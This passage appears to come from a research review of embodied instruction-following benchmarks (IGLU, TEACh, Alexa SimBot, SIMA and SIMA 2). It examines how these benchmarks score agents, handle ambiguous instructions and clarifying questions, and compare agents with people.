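The top three teams averaged an MRR of 0.58. A model would get that score if it ranked the right question first for one instruction, second for another and fourth for a third, since (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 is 0.58. The baseline, a standard search-engine formula that matches words, scored 0.341, counting only the first 20 places. The teams improved on the baseline much more at ranking questions than at deciding when to ask.

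Even with ranking, only one question earns credit when several would be good. For "Destroy 2 purple blocks and then build 3 green blocks diagonally", the annotator asked which purple blocks to destroy. The instruction also leaves out where the green blocks should go. A model that ranked a question about their position first would lose marks, although a Builder would need that answer too.

### Scoring a structure

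Teams in the building track entered agents that moved around the zone, saw it from a first-person view, and placed or removed blocks. Each agent attempted each of the 96 tasks twice. The score was again an F1, this time measuring how well the agent's changes matched the required ones.

The algorithm in *IDAT* first finds the changes the agent made, by comparing the zone at the end with the zone at the start. Let M be the number of those changes, T the number that the task required, and I the number that match. The two ratios are I/T and I/M, and combining them gives

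F1 = 2I / (T + M).

(The paper calls I/T precision and I/M recall, the reverse of the usual names, but F1 is the same either way.)

If an instruction calls for five blocks and the agent places four, three of which match, then I/T is 3/5, I/M is 3/4, and F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. If the agent instead places three blocks and one matches, F1 is 2/8, or 0.25.

The winning entry, Brain Agent, scored 0.254. MHB-Pegasus came second with 0.178, and the organisers' baseline, MHB, scored 0.150. These scores are averages that give larger tasks more weight, so 0.254 could come from a few good structures and many failures, or from many partly correct structures.

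To decide what matches, the algorithm in *IDAT* searches for the alignment of the two structures with the greatest overlap. Pseudocode for the training reward in *IGLU 2022* tries every horizontal shift and all four quarter turns. If the F1 score used the same search, an agent that was told to build a row east of the tower and built it to the west could still get full marks, while a row in the wrong colour would get none. An agent would then lose little by guessing the direction, even though direction was one of the most common subjects of people's questions. *IDAT* says the offline metrics do not account for shifts, which is consistent with its algorithm only if it means that shifted structures are not penalised.

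### How much could ambiguity explain?

If 13% of the building tasks had instructions so unclear that an agent scored zero on them, and the agent built everything else perfectly, it would score about 0.87. If annotators had missed most of the unclear instructions and the true share were three times as high, the agent would still score about 0.61. The best agent scored 0.254, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

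One likely cause is the building itself. Kiseleva and colleagues trained an agent that received the target structure directly, with no language to interpret. It added or removed a single block successfully in almost 90% of episodes but completed whole structures in only 25% of trials. Errors on single blocks are enough to produce this drop, since an agent that gets each block right 90% of the time has about a 25% chance of getting 13 in a row right. The structures were randomly generated and the agent knew its exact position, so its task differed from the competition's. Still, perfect understanding of the instructions would not have been enough for an agent with this level of skill.

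MHB-Pegasus, the second-placed entry, replaced the language model in the MHB baseline. In that baseline, the language model turns the instruction into a list of block coordinates, a hand-written program puts the blocks in order, and a trained network moves around and places them one at a time. The replacement raised the score on BLEU, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference, from 0.3 to 0.95, but the F1 of the whole system rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. This could mean that the later stages are the main weakness, but BLEU may not be a reliable guide to whether the coordinates were right. A command with one wrong coordinate shares most of its text with the correct command and still puts the block in the wrong place.

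### Forty-five comparisons with people

The organisers also had people play with the agents on a Minecraft server called Greenlands. A person took the role of Architect, looked at a target structure and typed an instruction. The agent acted until it stopped or ran out of steps, and the person typed another instruction. This continued until the person declared the structure finished or gave up. Each participant played the same task with two agents, in random order and without knowing which was which, then chose the better one and wrote comments.

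No agent met the participants' expectations or completed the tasks. Mohanty and colleagues quote people who found an agent "largely unresponsive", or who watched it place blocks and immediately delete them. Others complained about blocks in the wrong colour or the wrong place. Agents often did something sensible in the first few turns and then began to act at random.

These games also contain some of the only evidence from IGLU about corrections. One participant asked Brain Agent for three blue blocks, and the agent built them facing the wrong way. When the participant tried to correct this, the agent "started building and destroying blocks randomly". People tended to give more specific instructions when they corrected an agent, so the agents in these exchanges failed despite receiving more information.

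The preferences were less clear-cut than the comments:

| Agent | Building F1 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 |
| MHB baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 |

The baseline had the lowest building score, but it won a larger share of its comparisons than MHB-Pegasus did and beat MHB-Pegasus directly, 9 to 6. Mohanty and colleagues still see an alignment between people's preferences and the offline scores, mainly because people generally preferred Brain Agent to MHB-Pegasus. They add that the result may not generalise.

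With so few games, the data don't support a conclusion in either direction. If participants had no real preference between the baseline and MHB-Pegasus, 15 comparisons would produce a split of 9 to 6 or wider about 61% of the time. Brain Agent beat MHB-Pegasus 10 to 7, and chance alone would also produce a split at least that wide more than 60% of the time. Brain Agent beat the baseline 7 to 6. If people preferred one agent to another 60% of the time, the organisers would have needed about 200 comparisons of that pair for a good chance of detecting the preference. The study had 45 across all three pairs. It also had only three agents, far fewer than the Playhouse team used when it compared its scripted probes with live tests.

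Participants could not choose a tie, so they had to pick a winner even when both agents had failed. Some choices may therefore reflect which agent seemed livelier or failed in a less irritating way. Mohanty and colleagues suggest adding a neutral option in future.

### Connecting questions to building

Teams submitted to the two tracks of the 2022 competition separately, and the organisers scored each track separately, though Kiseleva and colleagues hoped that someone would later combine the successful entries into one agent. A model in the questions track predicted whether an instruction was unclear and ranked some questions, but it received no answers. An agent in the building track could walk, jump, turn, choose a colour, and place or break a block, but it could not send a message. The competition could therefore measure whether a model's questions resembled people's, but not whether asking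 a question led to a better structure.

Mehta and colleagues tried to connect the two. They simplified the building task by removing movement and vision. BART, a language model, received the conversation and a written description of the existing blocks, then wrote out where the new blocks should go. With clumsy building ruled out, the remaining errors come from the instruction or from the model's understanding of it.

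They then gave the model four kinds of help:

- which region of the grid to build in
- how many blocks to place
- which direction to move its first attempt
- how many blocks in its first attempt were wrong

The last two resemble corrections, but they fix the agent's mistakes and leave the instruction unchanged. A program, not a person, generated the help by filling in a template such as "You should place 3 blocks" from the correct answer. In a second version, the model had to predict the help itself.

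The score is the average number of blocks that match the target after alignment. People's own structures averaged 3.40 blocks per instruction.

| Help | Taken from the correct answer | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Region | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Number of blocks | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Direction to move | 1.66 | 1.74 |
| Number of wrong blocks | 1.46 | 1.67 |

All four kinds of accurate help raised the score, though some of the gains were small. The paper puts the gain from knowing the number of wrong blocks at about 25%, but the figures in its table give 16%. Even the best result left the model at about half the blocks people placed.

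Mehta and colleagues also used the help to make the model ask questions. The model first builds without help, then builds again with each kind of help, which it predicts for itself. If one kind changes the number of blocks it places by more than a set threshold, the program treats this as a sign of confusion and asks a ready-made question about that subject, such as which quadrant the block should go in. The simulated Architect answers accurately. With these exchanges, the score rose from 1.26 to 1.29, which may be just noise.

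Questions could still be useful in this task despite the weak result. The method can ask only about the four subjects for which it has help, and these don't include colour, one of the most common gaps in people's instructions. It may also have detected confusion in the wrong places. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't always recognise when it needs help.

It is also unclear whether the larger gains came from the information in the help. When the model predicted which direction to move its blocks, it was right only about 30% of the time on the test set, barely better than a random choice among four directions. Yet these predictions produced the highest score in the study, above the score with directions that were always correct. Mehta and colleagues suggest that wrong help did little harm because the first attempt was usually wrong as well, while correct help narrowed the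 options. That doesn't easily explain why poor directions worked better than accurate ones. Training with the extra sentence may also have changed how the model built in general. With self-predicted directions it placed an average of 3.28 blocks, compared with 2.56 without help, and the score doesn't subtract anything for surplus blocks. If this is the main reason for the gain, the original instructions may already have contained enough information, but the model wasn't using it.

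### Language models and the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus

The IGLU agents date from 2021 and 2022, and BART was a small model even for 2023. *IDAT* describes GPT-4o and Gemini, large models that handle both text and images, as promising for improving on the competition's results. The building scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model could follow the same instructions.

Researchers have since returned to the older conversations with language models in mind. In *MDC-R*, Madge, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) had experts annotate references in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, including words such as "it" and "that" whose meaning depends on the conversation or the scene. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) combines these annotations with a separate set that marks clarifying questions. The paper examines whether people ask for clarification when a reference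 is ambiguous and whether language models behave differently. It also compares models trained or prompted to reason step by step with ordinary ones, because it describes asking clarifying questions as still difficult for language models.

In IGLU, an instruction counts as unclear because an annotator asked about it, so an ambiguous instruction is labeled clear if the annotator missed the ambiguity or guessed the meaning. The combined annotations include experts' independent annotations of the references, so researchers can find ambiguous instructions that Builders carried out without asking, and questions that Builders asked when the reference was clear.

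## TEACh: household chores carried out through dialogue

TEACh (Task-driven Embodied Agents that Chat) is a collection of more than 3,000 typed conversations in which one person directs another through chores in a simulated home. Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) published it with three tests for agents. People in TEACh got answers to their questions, unlike the annotators who asked about unclear instructions in IGLU's single exchanges. The conversations contain unscripted omissions, questions and corrections. But the chores came from scripted task definitions, and two of the three tests don't let the agent ask questions.

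### The Commander and the Follower

Each session paired two Mechanical Turk workers, a Commander and a Follower. The Commander could see the task, the remaining steps and a map of the room, and could search for objects by name. The Commander had only a floating camera, so the Follower had to walk around, pick things up, slice, pour and switch appliances on. The Follower didn't know the task, but either player could type in a chat window at any time. The Commander ended the session when the screen showed that the task was complete.

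TEACh has 12 types of task, from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. Padmakumar and colleagues collected 4,365 sessions for $105,000. Pairs finished the task in 3,320 of them, and the researchers kept 3,047 of those after dropping some that didn't replay properly. (The paper reports a human success rate of 74.17%, although 3,320 out of 4,365 is 76%.) The common causes of failure that the researchers list had little to do with language. The simulator prevented people from putting objects down, objects were hard to see, connections dropped, and partners stopped responding.

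A session averaged 131.80 Follower actions, compared with about 50 in ALFRED, and 13.67 messages. The simplest chores, though, were about as long as a typical ALFRED task. Making coffee took about 55 actions and 8 messages, while preparing breakfast took about 295 actions and 28 messages. The two datasets differ more in how people wrote the language. ALFRED's workers described a demonstration that a planner had already finished, whereas TEACh's Commanders wrote during the task and could see it go wrong.

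### A mug in the wrong place

One session in the paper's appendix includes the request "can you make me a coffee please?" This gives the goal but not the method or the location of anything the Follower will need. The Commander then gives the wrong location for the mug. The Follower searches, finds nothing and sends messages such as "Where can I find a mug?" and "I can't seem to see a mug". The Commander then corrects the location without changing the goal.

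Another Commander with the same task broke it into small steps, starting with washing a dirty mug that was in the fridge. When the mug wouldn't fit in the sink, the Commander suggested clearing the sink first, although the Follower hadn't asked for help.

Followers also filled in missing instructions on their own. In one salad session, the Follower sliced the tomato and lettuce before the Commander mentioned it, but forgot to put the salad on a plate until the Commander told them to. Anyone who has made a salad knows to slice the tomato, so the Commander could safely leave that out.

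In one session, the corrections concern the goal itself. The task was to put all the tissue boxes on one side table, but the Commander didn't realise they had to share a table and sent the Follower to the wrong place. At one point the Follower asked, "which table? the one with the other tissue box?" The success function had required a single table from the start, so the Commander was discovering what the task was, although Padmakumar and colleagues describe this Commander as someone who "keeps changing their mind".

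### One goal, split between two people

Padmakumar and colleagues defined every task in a small formal language. Each definition lists the conditions objects must meet, how many objects must meet them, and how the objects relate to each other. The coffee task is complete when a mug is clean and filled with coffee. Forks spread over two tables satisfy "Put all X on Y", while "Put all X in one Y" requires a single table. The same definition produces the sentences on the Commander's screen, such as "The bread needs to be sliced using a knife."

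The Commander then restates these sentences in chat. *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents* (Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) includes an exchange in which the Follower offers help and the Commander types "please serve 1 slice of tomato in a bowl". The Commander chose the wording, but the request fits a template in the task set, "N slices of X in Y". The Follower asks where to find a bowl and learns that there is one in the microwave.

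Information is missing in TEACh because the designers gave the task to one person, the Commander, and the ability to act to another. The Commander wants only to complete the task as the success function defines it, so every question about the goal has a definite answer on the Commander's screen. By contrast, a person at home who asks for coffee may want a particular mug, or may not have decided between coffee and tea.

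The instructions to the workers widened the gap. Padmakumar and colleagues told Commanders not to give all the steps of a long task at once. Their bad example was a Commander who says that all the forks go in the sink and immediately says where both forks are. Such a message is helpful, but it would have left the Follower with little to ask. The researchers also told Followers to open with "What should I do today?", to report each finished step and request the next, and to ask the Commander to search for objects.

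The Follower could also find most of the missing information without help. Asking where the bowl is saves time, but the Follower would eventually find it by opening every cupboard. In the three-mug example, by contrast, the agent can search the whole house and still not know which mug the person wants. Some of the missing information in TEACh can come only from the Commander, though, such as the number of slices or which dishes make up breakfast.

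TEACh also leaves out sessions that ended in failure. If a misunderstanding kept two people from finishing the task, their conversation isn't in the data, so an agent that uses TEACh is trained only on misunderstandings that people repaired or that didn't stop them from finishing.

### What the players typed

Gella and colleagues sorted the messages by dialogue act, the function a message serves in the conversation. They defined 18 acts and had expert annotators label about 39,500 messages, splitting the 7% that served more than one function. Two annotators agreed closely on a sample of 235 messages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 out of 1. IGLU's annotators agreed much less, but they had the harder job of judging whether an instruction was clear.

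| Dialogue act | Example | Count | Main speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "fill the mug with coffee" | 11,019 | Commander |
| Acknowledgement | "perfect" | 7,421 | Follower |
| Object location or detail | "knife is behind the sink" | 6,946 | Commander |
| Request for an instruction | "what should I do today?" | 4,043 | Follower |
| Positive feedback | "great job" | 2,745 | Commander |
| Greeting | "hello" | 2,565 | Both |
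| Request for a location or detail | "where is the mug?" | 2,010 | Follower |
| Other information | "Mug is already clean" | 1,148 | Commander |
| Request for confirmation | "Should I clean the cup?" | 726 | Follower |
| Request for other information | "How many slices of tomato?" | 675 | Follower |
| Miscellaneous | "ta-da" | 607 | Both |
| Request for more tasks | "Is there anything else to do" | 503 | Follower |
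| Comment on the interface | "Which button opens drawer" | 486 | Both |
| Yes | "Yes" | 460 | Commander |
| Report of failure | "not able to do it" | 408 | Follower |
| No | "No" | 161 | Commander |
| Either-or question | "yellow or blue mug?" | 123 | Follower |
| Negative feedback | "that is not correct" | 46 | Commander |

Followers asked roughly 7,800 questions across the six categories of request and question. In nearly 60% of these, they asked for the next instruction or for more to do, as the guidelines instructed, and in another quarter they asked for an object's location or similar details. Only about 90 were either-or questions like "yellow or blue mug?", roughly one for every 34 sessions. About 670 were requests for other information, such as the number of tomato slices.

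Gella and colleagues also note that people rarely clarified ambiguity, and they put rare functions like this one in the miscellaneous category. A model trained on these conversations would therefore get thousands of examples of "What next?" but few of "Which one do you mean?"

The table can't be used to count corrections. Explicit negative feedback is extremely rare, but Commanders can also make corrections through instructions, such as "put it on the other table", and the scheme has no separate label for these.

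Gella and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the next dialogue act from the conversation so far. When they supplied the previous labels and the identity of the next speaker, it predicted a Follower's next act correctly 50% to 55% of the time. Because the input already indicated that the Follower would type the next message, this result doesn't measure whether an agent could tell when to stop working and ask.

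### Three benchmarks

Padmakumar and colleagues built three tests from the sessions. Deitke and colleagues include TEACh, alongside ALFRED, among the language challenges in their review.

**Execution from Dialog History (EDH)** uses pieces of sessions, each ending when someone types a message or the session finishes. The agent receives the messages so far and the human Follower's earlier actions and views, and has to continue the work. A piece requires about 20 actions on average, about five of which involve handling objects. A program compares the agent's changes to the room with those the human Follower made in the same piece.

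**Trajectory from Dialog (TfD)** puts the agent in the room as it was at the start and gives it the whole conversation at once, without showing when each message arrived. The agent has to do the entire chore, which took the human Follower about 130 actions. In the coffee session, it would read both the wrong location of the mug and the correction before acting.

In **Two-Agent Task Completion (TATC)**, researchers supply both a Commander and a Follower and use no recorded conversation. The Commander is a simulated user, a program that plays the instructor. It has to look up the task and send it to the Follower in messages. The Follower can reply, and the Commander answers its questions.

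EDH and TfD replay finished dialogues between a human Commander and a human Follower. The agent can move and handle objects but cannot send messages, so it can get an answer only if the Follower asked the question. If the Follower happened to notice the knife and never asked about it, the agent has to find the knife without help.

Missing information is unlikely to be the main obstacle in TfD. Every conversation comes from a successful session, so the messages and the view of the room were enough for a person to finish the chore. Much of the difficulty is in sorting through the messages. Some are greetings, some are out of date, and others appear in the wrong order because the two people typed at the same time. In one bathroom session, the Commander's answer arrived before the Follower's question, "What task do I do today?"

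All three tests report the share of attempts in which the agent achieved everything required, and the average share of individual conditions that it met. For EDH and TfD, a further version penalises detours. If the human took L actions and the agent took L′, the program multiplies the score m to get

m × L / max(L, L′).

An agent that succeeds but takes twice as many actions as the human gets half marks. One that succeeds with fewer actions than the human gets full marks but no bonus.

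### Success rates

The first model Padmakumar and colleagues tested was the Episodic Transformer (E.T.), a network designed for ALFRED, which they trained by behavioural cloning on the recorded sessions. *Don't Copy the Teacher* (Min, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compared it with two later systems, Symbiote and FILM. Symbiote was a strong entry on the EDH leaderboard. FILM, another system from ALFRED, builds a map of the room and translates the language into a task type and the objects involved, then plans from those.

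These are success rates on the validation sets, in percent. "Familiar" rooms also appear in the training data:

| Model | EDH, familiar | EDH, new | TfD, familiar | TfD, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.T. without language | 5.1 | 3.9 | – | – |
| E.T. | 10.2 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Symbiote | 16.1 | 10.1 | – | – |
| FILM | 14.3 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The EDH figures for E.T. come from two versions of the model, each the best on its set of rooms, but even so, language helped only a little. In familiar rooms, the difference from the version without language was too small to rule out chance. On the separate test set in new rooms, the best version of E.T. succeeded in 5.7% of pieces and the version without language in 4.2%. Because E.T. makes so little use of clear messages, we can't learn much from it about how agents handle unclear ones.

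On ALFRED, E.T. had completed 38% of tasks in familiar rooms and 9% in new ones, even though ALFRED tasks are longer than an EDH piece. Padmakumar and colleagues point to TEACh's more complicated language, which includes two speakers, small talk and references to earlier messages. The amount of training data may also have mattered, since TEACh has 1,482 training sessions and ALFRED has about 8,000 demonstrations in all. Starting E.T. from weights learned on ALFRED produced no statistically significant gain.

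FILM has the best TfD result in the table. Its language component converts a conversation into a task type with slots for the objects, which suits TEACh because every conversation there began as one of 12 scripted task types. This approach would be less useful for a request that fits none of those types.

For TATC, Padmakumar and colleagues wrote rules for both agents instead of training them. When the Follower ran out of actions, it sent "What should I do next?" The Commander replied with a list of movements and screen positions, such as go forward twice, turn right and pick up the mug at a given point in the image. The Follower only had to carry out the list, so unclear language couldn't cause a failure.

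The pair still completed only 24.4% of tasks, after about 150 hours of engineering. They completed about half of the coffee-making, cleaning and tidying tasks, but none in four task types, including toast and breakfast, because the researchers hadn't managed to write working rules for them. Without those four types, the success rate is about 35%. The remaining failures came from incomplete rules and awkward cases in the simulator, which any agent that talks to a Commander would also face.

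Researchers were still using TEACh in 2026, when *Functional Cache Grafting* (Chun, Choi and colleagues) included it in tests of a system in which a language model writes control programs for robots and reuses functions that have worked before. On average across experiments on TEACh, ALFRED and a benchmark for robot arms, the system's success rate was 18.31% higher than that of a rival method, RAGCache, and it wrote programs 2.3 times as fast. The success figure isn't for TEACh alone, so it can't be compared with the table above. Because the system repairs faulty code, and Chun and colleagues define each instruction as specifying a goal condition, its success rate could rise without any improvement in handling incomplete requests.

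### Copying people's mistakes

Min and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't train agents to imitate TEACh's human Followers, who wandered, played around and made mistakes. In 27% of training demonstrations, the Follower did something to an object and immediately undid it, usually by putting the object down and picking it up again. In 25%, the Follower's actions didn't match the dialogue.

E.T. learned these habits and exaggerated them. It did something and then undid it in 46% of tasks in familiar rooms and 48% in new ones, compared with 5% and 3% for Symbiote and none for FILM. E.T. also sometimes repeated the same pointless action ten or more times. A person who turns in a circle may be looking for a mug, but an agent that copies the movement doesn't necessarily use what comes into view. Behavioural cloning has a similar problem with questions, because the recording shows that someone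 asked but not what they were unsure about.

EDH scoring has a related problem, because it treats the human's changes to the room as the correct answer. If the human Follower left the coffee machine off, an agent that leaves it on can fail, even though nobody mentioned the machine. Min and colleagues found state changes not directly connected to the dialogue in 39% of validation demonstrations in familiar rooms and 36% in new ones. Padmakumar and colleagues had filtered the EDH pieces to keep only changes that contribute to the task, but Min and colleagues still found many flawed pieces.

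In such a case, the agent has to guess a detail that the Commander never requested and may not have cared about. A clarifying question wouldn't help even if the agent could ask one, because the Commander would have no reason to give the answer that the program checks for.

TfD avoids this problem because it checks the final state against the task definition. Min and colleagues blame E.T.'s much lower score on TfD on its copied mistakes and poor understanding of high-level goals. The length of TfD tasks could also explain the drop. A session yields an average of 3.7 EDH pieces, and an agent with an independent 10% chance on each would finish a whole session only about 0.02% of the time. Both E.T. and FILM did better than that. The gap between the two models on TfD is better evidence for the criticism than E.T.'s drop, since both models faced the same long tasks.

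### Answers that agents didn't use

Min and colleagues also tested whether agents used the answers to questions in the dialogue. They selected tasks in which the human Follower had taken a relevant object out of a closed container, such as a fork from a cabinet. These tasks made up 23% of the validation tasks in familiar rooms and 25% in new ones. For each success, they checked whether the agent had used the information about the container.

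In familiar rooms, E.T. completed 9.0% of these tasks and FILM completed 9.6%, but neither used the information in any task it completed. Symbiote didn't complete any. In new rooms, E.T. completed about 2% and FILM about 1%, again without using the information. Min and colleagues conclude that the models are "simply ignoring the language instructions".

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The automatic selection relied on the closed container, so some of these Followers may have found the object without asking. An agent could also understand "in the cabinet left to the refrigerator" but fail to reach the cabinet, open it or recognise the fork. The test gives the same score to an agent that ignored the answer and one that couldn't act on it. To tell them apart, researchers could change the location in the recorded answer and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

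Ignoring the answer isn't always a mistake either. If the task calls for one fork and the Commander says where to find it, the agent can still take a closer one from the table. This would be wrong if the Commander wanted a particular fork, but TEACh's definitions specify the types of objects and their condition, so any fork that meets the conditions will do.

### The SimBot Challenge

Amazon brought household agents to the public with the Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge, in which university teams competed to build robot assistants for a simulated environment. Shi, Ball and colleagues (2023) introduce the challenge in *Alexa, play with robot*. According to *Amazon Reveals Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge Competitors*, a trade-press report, the competition ran in tandem with the release of TEACh.

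Ten teams reached the phase with live users, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Illinois Team, KingFisher, One of Ten Teams to Advance* (2023). Alexa customers could start a game by saying "Alexa, play with robot" to an Echo Show or Fire TV, then rate the robot and leave feedback for the students. *Amazon Picks Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge Finalists* adds that the final stage depended partly on this feedback and that players coached the robots through increasingly difficult tasks.

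Unlike TEACh's Commanders, these players had chosen to play, spoke aloud, and hadn't read pages of guidelines about giving one step at a time. They could also react to what the robot did, which the recorded Commanders in EDH and TfD can't. If the robot misunderstood, the player could try to correct it by rephrasing the instruction.

The goals still came from the game. *Alexa Arena* (2023) describes a platform for such agents with missions, visual effects and on-screen elements that guide the user through the task. A user who reads a mission on the screen and tells a robot to carry it out is in much the same position as a TEACh Commander.

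Players can also work around a robot's poor understanding. *Dialogue with Robots* (2024) notes that Alexa Arena allows "verbal joystick" commands such as "turn left" and "move forward", although its tasks also need dialogue and descriptions of how objects relate to each other. Suppose a robot goes to the wrong table and the player steers it to the right one with small commands. The mission would still count as completed, even though the robot misunderstood the original instruction and needed simpler ones. The player's rating might reflect annoyance at this, but it would also reflect slow responses, speech recognition errors and whether the game was fun. To measure how well the robot understood, researchers would need to compare each player's first request with what the robot did before the player stepped in.

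## SIMA and SIMA 2: natural-language instructions in video games

DeepMind's SIMA project (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) moved agents from simulated houses to commercial video games, where players fly spaceships, run factories or control a goat. The first version, from 2024, followed short commands such as "climb the ladder" and could not reply. SIMA 2, from 2025, contains a version of Gemini, Google's large language model, and can talk with the person instructing it. DeepMind tested both agents mostly on short, direct instructions. It demonstrated SIMA 2 handling indirect requests and asking clarifying questions, but reported no success rates for either.

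### Ten-second tasks

The aim of SIMA was an agent that could do anything a person can do in any simulated 3D world, according to *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024). Google DeepMind (2024) said when it announced SIMA that the work was not about high game scores. SIMA sees the same screen as a human player, receives a typed instruction, and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It can't look up objects' locations in the game's internal records. It learned from games such as the space exploration game No Man's Sky and the Viking survival game Valheim, and from research environments that included the Playhouse.

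The team trained SIMA by behavioural cloning on recordings of human players. In some, one person played freely, and the instructions were written afterwards to describe what the player had done. In others, a setter instructed a solver, as in the Playhouse, but the two shared one view of the game. The instructions written afterwards have the same limitation as ALFRED's. Nobody could misunderstand them, because the action came first.

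Most of the training used instructions that a player can complete in less than about 10 seconds. Short tasks carry over well between games, since "turn left" means the same in all of them. For longer tasks, the user has to give a suitable sequence of commands, much as players in Alexa Arena steered robots with small movements. The user then does most of the planning, and each command leaves little time for a misunderstanding to develop or for the user to correct the agent midway.

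Training in many environments helped SIMA outperform agents trained in only one by an average of 67% on the same test instructions. Agents that had never trained in a particular game could still follow general commands there, such as "go down the hill".

The team also used classifier-free guidance, a technique that gives the instruction more influence over the agent's actions. The network scores each possible action twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and combines the scores:

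s = s(with) + λ × (s(with) − s(without)),

where λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the agent faces a tree with an axe in its hand and the instruction is "turn left". Chopping scores 3 without the instruction and 2.5 with it, while turning scores 0.5 without it and 2 with it. Without guidance the agent would chop. With λ = 1, chopping drops to 2 and turning rises to 3.5, so it turns. In three research environments, SIMA did noticeably worse without guidance. The technique can only strengthen what the instruction contains, though. If three mugs fit "pick up the mug", it favours all three.

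### From verbs to tasks

The evaluation had 1,485 tasks in seven environments, divided into nine skill categories such as movement, navigation and resource gathering. The team scored them in three main ways:

| Method | Where the team used it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state of the simulation | Research environments | "lift the green cube" |
| Software that reads on-screen text | Mainly No Man's Sky and Valheim | "collect wood" |
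| Usually five expert judges per video | Commercial games, where no automatic check was available | "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay" |

To write the human-judged tasks, Abi Raad and colleagues listed verbs that are frequent in English and added others that had come up in play and in tests of the agents. They used these verbs in instructions and paired the instructions with saved points in the games. The instructions range from "turn left" to "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing".

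This gives the tasks more natural wording than a template would, but the frequency of a verb doesn't measure what speakers leave out. Someone playing alongside a friend might just say "grab that", while a researcher who wants to test "take" on a farm has to decide what the agent should take, and will probably name it in the instruction. The pitchfork instruction even specifies who is holding the pitchfork.

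The team took care that agents couldn't succeed without the instruction. If a scene contains only a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent can guess what to do, so the scene needs to allow several tasks. An agent trained without language performed very poorly across the environments. In TEACh, by contrast, E.T. did only slightly better with language than without it, so SIMA's scores are better evidence of instruction following than E.T.'s.

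Some tests in the research environments gave the agent a new goal while it was pursuing another, to see whether it would switch, but Abi Raad and colleagues give no separate score for these tests. Switching is also easier than handling many corrections, because the agent can forget the old goal if the new one is complete. A correction such as "no, the blue one" makes sense only together with the earlier instruction.

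### A pile of rocks

Abi Raad and colleagues mention "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot" as an instruction that may not correspond to any state the environment records. A commercial game might display a message when the player collects a rock, but probably not when the player piles rocks up.

"Pile" is vague, so even a programmer with access to the position of every rock would need to choose cutoffs, perhaps at least four rocks within half a metre of each other. "This spot" depends on where the speaker is standing or looking. The purpose of the pile matters too, since four rocks hidden in tall grass would meet those cutoffs without marking anything. Another of the paper's examples, "see if you can jump over this chasm", has an unclear success condition, because an agent that jumps and falls in has arguably done what the speaker asked.

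Human judges can handle such cases, but they are slow and expensive. SIMA's judges had played the relevant game for at least 16 hours. Like the Playhouse raters, they watched recordings and couldn't know what a particular speaker had wanted.

### Why people scored only 60%

The team compared SIMA with people on an additional set of No Man's Sky tasks. Experienced players who had contributed to the training data succeeded on 60% of the tasks, SIMA on 34%, and the agent without language on 11%. The judges didn't know that some of the players were human.

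The judging was deliberately strict. An attempt failed if the player did something irrelevant first, even if they then completed the task. Some people apparently failed because they opened the starship menu before recharging their mining beam, or switched to another mode before mining oxygen, though they may have understood the instruction. A player who was unsure what an instruction required might also open a menu to find out, and would fail for doing so.

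Abi Raad and colleagues add that a score of 100% may be impossible because judges disagree on more ambiguous tasks. For example, suppose each judge has a 70% chance of accepting a reasonable attempt at a vague instruction. That attempt would score 70% on average, or pass about 84% of the time under a majority vote of five. They don't report how many tasks were ambiguous in this way, so we can't tell how much of the missing 40% comes from ambiguity, detours or ordinary mistakes.

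Ambiguity is a less plausible explanation for the gap between people and SIMA, since both had the same instructions and judges. Strict scoring could have hurt SIMA more if it wandered more than people did before acting. Across the whole evaluation, SIMA also tended to do worse at skills that need precise actions or spatial understanding, such as combat, tool use and building.

### Gemini at the controls

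DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025, and *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) described it in detail in December. The first SIMA learned its vocabulary only from the instructions in its gameplay data. SIMA 2 is a small Gemini model, Flash-Lite, trained further on games. It produces text, which software converts into key presses, mouse movements, private reasoning and messages to the user.

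Most of the new training data was recorded human play, which contained no reasoning or dialogue. The team therefore selected a relatively small number of recordings in which a player had completed one instruction, and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue to fit them. The paper lists examples of correcting errors, answering questions about the screen and following several instructions in a row, but not of asking what the user meant. In these recordings the player had already settled on one meaning, so Gemini Pro would have had to invent a reason for the question.

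SIMA 2 then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with three parts: a starting state, an instruction and a function that verifies success. Scripted tasks have the same parts, but most of the ideas for these tasks came from people. The team put participants into random game states, asked them to explore and suggest things to do, and kept only tasks that a person could complete within a time limit. Each task also needed a verification function, which would exclude most requests like the pile of rocks.

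The Playhouse agent that learned from scripted rewards on six kinds of task did poorly on human instructions. SIMA 2 also learned from programmed checks, but on far more varied tasks, and its advantage over SIMA 1 was about as large on human-judged tasks as on automatically scored ones. This fits the idea that the Playhouse agent's main problem was too little variety. The evidence is weak, however, because SIMA 2 also had Gemini's knowledge, and the paper gives no game scores from before and after the reinforcement learning.

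### A harder evaluation

The team also expanded its tests, often with ten times as many automatically scored tasks or more. It made some of them stricter:

- On-screen text that signals success has to stay visible for several seconds, so opening the right menu by accident and closing it again no longer counts.
- In some tasks, the agent fails if it performs too many actions after finishing.
- In sequential tasks, the agent receives each instruction after completing the previous one and has to complete them all.

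All of these changes test control, persistence and knowing when to stop. The user never changes an instruction halfway through.

Bolton and colleagues show the overall results as charts. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives the figures:

| Player | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | 31% |
| SIMA 2 | 65% |
| People | 71% |

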